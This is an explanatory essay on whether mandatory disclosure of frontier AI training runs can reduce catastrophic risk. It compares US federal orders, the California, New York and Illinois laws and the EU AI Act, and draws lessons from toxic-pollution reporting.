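# Can mandatory disclosure of frontier training runs reduce AI risk?

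## What is a frontier training run, and how could reporting it reduce risk?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. A training run is the computation that produces such a model from data. It takes weeks or months and is very expensive. Outsiders have often learned of a run only when the company announced the result. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make developers report on some of this work, such as how they assess severe risks, how a model did in tests, or what has gone wrong.

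Mandatory disclosure requires a developer to give information to the public or to an authority, but does not set a level of safety the developer must reach. Lawmakers hope that the information will still change what developers do. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, which the US state laws define broadly as the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

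### How developers make and use a frontier model

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. He also describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

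The second stage can add a lot to a model's capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A report on pretraining alone would have made the two models look nearly the same.

Developers also test for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one demanding kind of test. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers tie such tests to decisions in a safety framework, a published account of how the company assesses severe risks and what it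 will do about them.

The company may already be using the model internally by the time the tests are done, and this use can continue for months before release, or without any release. When Anthropic published its loss data in December 2026, the charts included internal models from August, September and November that had never been available to the public. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A reporting duty that begins at release would not cover this period of internal use.

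Lawmakers need some way to decide which runs count, and the usual yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 training tokens (20 trillion), the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would take about ten weeks. With a fifth fewer tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold that several rules use.

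An estimate of training compute counts only the parameters the model activates for each token, which in many models are just part of the network. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation, because the model generates many attempts and the developer then trains on some of them.

Compute is also an imprecise measure of capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far less, and some advanced the frontier. 机器之心 credits that disclosure to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed his clarification that the figure includes later training. A reporting requirement that starts at 10^26 operations could therefore miss some of the models it was most meant to cover.

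### What developers could report, and to whom

Reporting could start before the run does. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could report at that point: the expected start and end dates, compute, and capability level; the computing cluster; and a description of the data, including whether it contains biological sequences. The list also covers security, how staff will watch for surprises during the run, and which testers will examine the model and for how many weeks.

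Belfield argues that companies already hold all of this information, so reporting it takes little work compared with the run itself. Regulators could also check the reported items against each other. Scaling laws, which link compute and data to performance, imply that a run's duration, compute, dataset and expected capability should be consistent with one another. If a company reports an enormous run but a modest model, a regulator has a reason to ask questions.

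After a training run, developers can report test results, safeguards and incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes near misses, which are harms that could have happened but did not. Developers' internal use of their models is a newer subject for reporting. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls on developers to disclose their policies on when to scale up, how to reveal dangerous capabilities and how to limit the risks of internal use. Anthropic voluntarily gives information of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

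Who receives a report matters as much as what it contains. Anyone can read a public report, such as a safety framework or a published account of a model's tests. A confidential report goes only to an authority, and the law may bar that authority from passing it on. An incident report is a notice to an authority, due within a set time, that something has gone wrong. Kolt and colleagues propose sending details of training runs only to governments, because competitors could profit from them, and sharing findings on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They concede that these categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is a safeguard that also improves the product. For security, Belfield suggests that developers state publicly that their protection is adequate but give the details only to the government, because attackers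 could read them in a public report.

A report can influence only decisions that have not yet been made. US employers must give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, but *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) found that this notice usually comes too late for workers or unions to change the decision. Similarly, a model report published on release day can still influence how customers use the model or what the developer does next time, but the training and internal use have already happened. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government database in which developers would register each qualifying model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. That is earlier than release day but later than Belfield's list.

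### How disclosure differs from standards, licensing and liability

A developer can comply with a pure disclosure duty by truthfully reporting that its safeguards are poor. A safety standard, by contrast, requires the developer to take particular measures or achieve particular results. Under licensing, the developer needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model, and the authority can refuse. Under liability, a court orders the developer to pay after harm has occurred.

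Proposals for AI often separate reporting from other forms of regulation. McKernon and colleagues deliberately exclude licensing and mandatory standards from their registry. In a 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, the evaluation group METR listed the reporting of large training runs separately from outside oversight of safety plans and from required security measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes well beyond reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation to include audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

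According to Fung and colleagues, disclosure differs from standards and pollution taxes in the signal that managers receive. Managers know whether they comply with a standard, and they know the price set by a pollution tax. Under disclosure, they have to infer what the public wants from how readers respond to the report, and neither managers nor readers have to act. This gives managers much more latitude but makes the results much harder for lawmakers to predict.

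That latitude is too much for some hazards. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the closing chapter of the same book, uses leaded gasoline as an example. Congress could have required gas stations to label it and let drivers choose. But people in some towns would have kept breathing more lead than people in others, and because lead damages children's nervous systems, the government banned it. On this account, disclosure suits a problem only if it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others.

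Catastrophic risk from AI looks more like lead than like the usual subjects of disclosure law, because even if four out of five developers respond to public pressure, the fifth can still cause the disaster. The same chapter also calls for an agreed measure of improvement, which AI safety lacks. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for pacing development. Kaplan replied within two weeks that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

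The best argument for requiring reports is that a legislature cannot write a sensible standard for a technology it does not understand. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose foundation models. Reports might supply the knowledge that a later standard needs. They can also support liability, since a company's own test results are evidence of what it knew. Even a bare registry entry helps, because it typically names the person on whom a plaintiff or prosecutor can serve papers, which McKernon and colleagues describe as the usual first step toward legal action. But liability alone is a weak defense against a catastrophe, since no company can pay out more than it owns.

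### How a report could change what a developer does

The standard account of how disclosure works comes from outside AI. Fung, Graham and Weil use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that require companies or agencies to publish specific, standardized facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries. These rules are narrower than a general right to know. For them to work, according to *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), people must see and understand the new information and use it in their choices, and the company must then notice those choices and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal.

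For disclosure to work, both the people who receive the information and the organizations that disclose it have to use it in their routine decisions. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, understand it at once and can go elsewhere, and owners notice when they lose customers. Fung and colleagues contrast this with the color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002. Anyone could read the colors, but hardly anyone knew what to do differently when the alert level was orange.

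People can also react to disclosure in ways that don't help. In the book's hypothetical example, shoppers read new nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or buy healthier cookies but eat more of them. The labels would then change behavior without reducing heart disease.

Company managers respond when the reaction to a disclosure affects something they care about and comes at a time when they can act. Fung and colleagues observe that banks largely ignored public data on discriminatory lending in their daily business but gave it close attention when they wanted to merge, because they then had to satisfy community lending rules. Car makers could not respond quickly to falling sales of rollover-prone models, because designing a new car took three or four years.

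For AI, the action cycle becomes a five-step disclosure chain. The law has to cover the activity, and the developer has to report it accurately. Someone able to judge the report has to read it and act on it. Finally, the developer has to change its conduct.

The people who interpret a disclosure need not be the people who act on it. A regulator who learns of a dangerous capability can order more tests or draft a rule. Customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can sell. A journalist can compare what a developer promised with what it did, and a plaintiff can bring the same comparison to court. Outside analysts may interpret a disclosure quickly, though that doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) showed that the loss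 had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, at 0.156 a year compared with 0.022.

Managers and staff may respond before any outsider does. After a US law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some of them said they had looked at the total for the first time, according to Fung and colleagues. Recruits may also influence companies. Amodei writes that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own strategy and gives no count of cases, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if recruits can find out what each company does.

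### Why one weak link spoils the chain

Suppose a developer has a dangerous practice that a report could reveal. The made-up probabilities below illustrate how quickly the chain's overall chance of success falls with each added step. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the activity | 0.8 | 0.80 |
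| The developer reports it accurately | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Someone able to judge the report reads it | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| That reader acts on it | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| The developer changes its conduct | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Each step has at least an even chance of succeeding, but the probability that the report leads to a fix is only about 0.08, or one in twelve. If the probability of accurate reporting drops from 0.7 to 0.1 and the other steps stay the same, the result falls to about 0.01. Perfect coverage would raise it from 0.08 to about 0.11, while making the developer certain to respond would double it. Lawmakers who focus only on what the law covers may therefore be working on the step where improvement would help least.

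Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. People tend to use overall averages instead, which mislead when the steps depend on each other. Suppose half of all reports go to a strong authority, for which the last three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the other half go to a weak one, for which they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, but the overall chance of a fix is now about 0.16, twice the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the strong authority.

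Dependence can also make things worse, which seems the more likely effect in AI. A developer with nothing to hide has every reason to report accurately, but its reports call for no action. If accuracy averages 0.7 across all reports but is only 0.4 for the embarrassing ones, the overall figure for the cases that call for action is about 0.05.

Repeated reporting helps up to a point. If each of five independent tries has a 0.084 probability of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 36 percent. But the tries are rarely independent, and if the law doesn't cover an activity, none of the reports will include it.

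Disclosure can also change behavior before anyone reacts to it. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had responded to the new disclosures. Their managers had apparently anticipated a reaction. A developer might likewise fix a safeguard because it would be embarrassing to describe, which would reduce risk even if nobody read the report. The product in the table omits this effect, so it is too low by that amount. But the effect will last only as long as managers think a reaction might come.

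### Why developers might not volunteer the information

If disclosure is useful, the market may produce it without a law. Economists call this argument unraveling. Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety scale that outsiders can check. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume each has the average score, 50. This makes the developers at 90 and 70 look less safe than they are, so they publish their scores. The average among the remaining three is 30, so the developer at 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer at 30 also publishes. Only the developer at 10 stays silent, and everyone can work out that it is the least safe.

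In practice, many sellers stay silent, and why they do is one of the three main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The argument holds only if disclosure costs the seller little. Buyers must also care about the quality in question, trust what sellers publish, know that silent sellers have information they could publish, and assume the worst of those who withhold it.

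The assumption that buyers are suspicious of silence has failed in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal private information or keep quiet. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses, so senders could benefit from withholding. Unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free. In Hotz and Xiao's model, better information can make customers more sensitive to price, so a high-quality firm may stay silent to avoid a price war.

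These assumptions hold even less well for AI. Publishing helps competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the loss data gives them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Outsiders can hardly be suspicious of a missing report on an internal model they don't know exists. And most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A customer who wants working code has little reason to pay extra to make a third party less likely to die in an attack, so a developer that discloses nothing may lose no business. This last problem seems the most serious. It would remain even if every buyer were perfectly informed and suspicious, and it also affects mandatory disclosure whenever a law relies on customers to react.

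Some companies do disclose voluntarily, and the events of late 2026 look a little like unraveling. OpenAI published its loss curve on November 22. Anthropic published its own on December 4, and Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind, with data that AI companies rarely share. However, both companies chose which measure to publish and when, and either can stop if its results become unflattering.

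## What do current laws make AI developers report?

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a developer to tell the government that it has started or is planning a frontier training run. The EU's AI Act comes close, because a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report other things, such as how they manage severe risks, what their assessments found before release and what has gone wrong. The US government required reports on planned runs under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

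### The federal order that covered planned runs

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or had shown an intent to develop them. The companies had to report any ongoing or planned training, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected those weights.

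The order also required companies to report the results of tests in which testers tried to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Until the government published guidance on such tests, the reports had to include results from any that dealt with biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The cluster reports would therefore have given officials a list of who could carry out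 a covered training run, including companies that had not reported one.

Under the order, the department also had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines for a large training run. Because the information would come from the cloud company, the developer would have less control over what the government learns.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defense. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the administration was preparing to survey AI companies under the act. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes the survey as a way for officials to learn about some of the companies' most sensitive projects, including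 their safety testing. Another law firm's report, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, says the Commerce Department sent the surveys to select companies that month.

The companies' answers do not appear to be public, and neither does any account of a decision that those answers changed. Officials may have used them without saying so publicly. The public evidence shows only that the survey reached the second step of the disclosure chain.

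*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed in September 2024 by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would make the survey routine. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would notify the bureau of any covered activity they planned for the next six months, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. The bureau would then send a questionnaire, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

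The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for models but covered fewer clusters. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal applied only to machines networked at 300 gigabits a second or faster, up from 100 in the order.

Under quarterly reporting, a company could plan, start and finish a training run between notifications. For example, a ten-week run decided on April 16 and started on April 20 would end on June 29, more than two weeks before the next notification was due. Few frontier runs would be missed this way, because companies have to arrange chips, data and staff well in advance, and notifications covering the next six months would include most of those plans.

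The department never finalized the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and the surveys had gone out only a year earlier, so the episode gives little evidence on whether reporting training runs makes anyone safer. It does show that a government can set up this kind of reporting quickly, since the first surveys went out about three months after the order.

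### California: reports at release and summaries of internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It followed from advice that Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of experts after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started training one and intend to use that much. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore come under the law on the day it starts a run, but the law does not require it to tell anyone that the run has started. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

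A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change.

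*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply by writing a framework with weak commitments and keeping them.

The next report is due when the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller frontier developer has to give only a website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework.

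Developers also have some say over when this duty applies. They must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

SB 53 requires no release report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. Its developer could publish the same information voluntarily, but a competitor with an equally capable model trained with as little compute could choose not to.

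SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. This is the only regular report under the law from which the state could learn about a model before its release. The office accepts these summaries and incident reports through the portal on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

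These summaries need to cover only whatever assessments exist, so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer assesses its models. The developer may also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" of its own choosing by notifying the office in writing.

The California Legislature ordered the office to review developers' incident reports but did not order it to review the summaries. It also authorized the office to pass incident reports, but not summaries, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Staff may well read the summaries anyway and raise the alarm if they find something frightening. But the summaries are the only reports that could describe an unreleased model, and the law does little to ensure that the later steps of the disclosure chain happen for them.

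According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of California's law would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models for internal use. Late amendments, which the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns, required confidential summaries instead. Other amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, exempted models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

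Any frontier developer, large or not, must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines such incidents narrowly. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What New York and Illinois add

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, although it began as a different kind of bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

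The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It requires the same reports at release and the same framework, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". The main recipient of the confidential reports is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

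New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also gives its office more control over the internal-use summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months, and the office may share them with other government bodies.

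A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement need only list the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. Starting a training run changes none of those details, so the office can use the statement to find out whom to contact, but not to learn that a run has begun.

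New York's office could ask for more, however, because the act lets it prescribe what the disclosure statement contains and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Officials might try to use this power to require notice of large training runs. But the act's examples, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, are more modest, and a developer could argue that notice of runs goes beyond what the legislature intended.

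Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of the California and New York provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

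Illinois differs most from the other two states in requiring a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance. It also requires the risk summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare companies.

Illinois will require annual disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, and frameworks and audits a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The release report is supposed to summarize assessments that the company made under its framework, but Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This gap probably won't matter much, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

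Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. That seems right for frameworks and release reports, but a developer could comply with all three laws without telling any state when a training run started, how much compute it was using or when it would end.

### The European Union: notification at a lower threshold

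The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring notice of a run. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the act's preamble, the deadline can fall before training ends because companies have to plan a run and set aside computing power in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold.

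The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 used in the three American state laws. The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, running at 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about six days and the American one in about 58. A developer that stopped training a model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations would not fall under any of the state laws because of that model, even though it would exceed the EU threshold almost tenfold.

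The notification only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, though the provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report more, including on the security of the training process, and Belfield's proposed list included even more.

Article 53 requires more detailed technical documentation. It covers the model's design and number of parameters, the training process and data, the compute, the training time and the energy use. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluations and adversarial testing. None of the three state frontier laws requires a developer to report a run's compute, its duration or the model's size. But the provider only has to hand over the Article 53 documentation when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority requests it, so its value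 depends on officials asking for it. The act separately requires a public summary of the training data. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, an earlier state law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

Most of the large developers have agreed to do more under a code of practice, which spells out how a company can comply with the act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the EU market, a report on its risks and safeguards.

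The code is formally voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta has, must show that it complies by other means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidance that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, based on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. None of the state laws requires follow-up reports, but developers may amend their first report if they learn more.

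The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The duties applied for about a year before that, but the Commission could not penalize companies for ignoring them. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to restrict or withdraw them.

The European system covers internal use poorly. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe should still notify the Commission early, but one that trains a model purely to speed up its own research, and never means to sell it there, has a decent argument that it need not notify the Commission. California's quarterly summaries would be more likely to include that model, provided it had passed 10^26 operations and the developer had assessed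 it.

The state laws and the EU act therefore have different gaps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU act covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. The EU act is broader, but California's narrower law may reach further when a company never releases a model.

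### The voluntary federal scheme and the bill in Congress

The US government returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, set up only a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model before release. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an expansion of national security oversight that stops short of licensing. In October the government had still not published the framework.

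Some of this testing happens anyway. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS. One advantage over a report is that officials can examine the model themselves instead of taking the company's word for what it can do. But testing can't begin until a model exists, and companies don't have to take part.

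Congress could create a federal reporting duty through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill from July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan proposed revisions to it on November 19. The bill is still only a proposal, so it does not bind any developer.

### How early would an authority hear about a run?

The table compares the rules. In all three states, the 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

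| Rule | Who it covers | What they report | To whom | When | Notice of a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Companies developing or planning models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data); holders of very large clusters | Planned and ongoing training, security, test results, clusters | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis | Yes, including planned runs |
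| Commerce Department proposal (September 2024, never final) | US companies with models above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Activities planned for the next six months; answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | Every quarter; first answers within 30 days | Yes, including planned runs |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | The public for the framework and release report; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | By release; summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | No |
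| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | Same, plus a statement identifying the company | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; statement every two years | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, framework and audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | The public; the emergency management agency and attorney general | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; statement every year | No |
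| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Notification and technical documentation; under the code, also a framework, model report and incident reports | The Commission and its AI Office | Notification within two weeks; documentation on request; model report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Yes, once the provider knows the model will pass the threshold |
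| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Access to the model | Federal government | Before release | No |

Suppose that on January 5 a developer settles on a plan for the ten-week run in the earlier example, which uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer starts training on March 1, finishes on May 10, uses the model internally over the summer and releases it in the United States and Europe on September 1.

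Under the Commerce Department's abandoned rule, the company would have had to notify the bureau by January 15, more than six weeks before the run began. The EU deadline would fall on about January 19, two weeks after the company learned that the model would pass 10^25 operations. Either authority could question the company while it could still change its security or testing plans.

California would receive no report in January or March. If in May the company assessed the risks of using the model internally, and it sent its summary at the end of June, the state would learn of the model four months after training began and seven weeks after it ended. The public would get its report on September 1. New York and Illinois would follow a similar schedule once their laws were fully in force, though both would already have the company's contact information.

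If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish the public report, and very possibly does not have to file the European notification either. It then has to submit only the confidential summary, if it has made an assessment to summarize, and an incident report if something goes badly wrong.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether companies can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An updated definition could cover capable models that now fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the legislature would have to pass a separate requirement for developers to notify the state of a training run.

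## Did reporting pollution and workplace hazards make firms cleaner and safer?

The AI laws are too new to have much of a track record, but American factories have been reporting their toxic pollution for almost 40 years. Economists have studied that mandate, later ones for greenhouse gases, drinking water and fracking, and a policy of publicizing workplace hazards. Most of the better studies find that firms improved, in some cases by less than a tenth and in others by much more. The workplace policy had the largest effect, but it differs from most AI disclosure because the government published what its own inspectors had found.

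### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans living near chemical plants wanted to know what those plants were releasing, but nobody kept a national record. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals each plant releases or ships away as waste.

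According to *Association between Six Environmental Chemicals and Lung Cancer Incidence*, a manufacturer must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The 2007 data covered nearly 650 chemicals and about 22,000 facilities, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *2007 Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Public Data Release Report* (2009).

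The inventory is close to a pure disclosure duty because, as Bazilchuk (2006) points out in *TRI*, it does not limit releases. She reports that residents use it to look up nearby plants, investment companies use it to check a firm before buying its shares, and emergency crews used it to find likely contamination after Hurricane Katrina.

Between 1988 and 1999, plants' reported releases fell by about 40 percent, and early studies of share prices suggested a reason. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the EPA first published the data in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures. On the first day, the reporting firms also lost an average of $4.1 million each in share value, relative to what the market's overall movement would predict. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose shares had dropped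 most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

These two results fit the disclosure chain, since readers reacted and the firms that suffered most then changed. They are weaker evidence that the reaction caused the change. A firm that has had an unusually dirty year will tend to look cleaner later, whatever its shareholders do. Konar and Cohen also had to measure the improvement with the firms' own figures.

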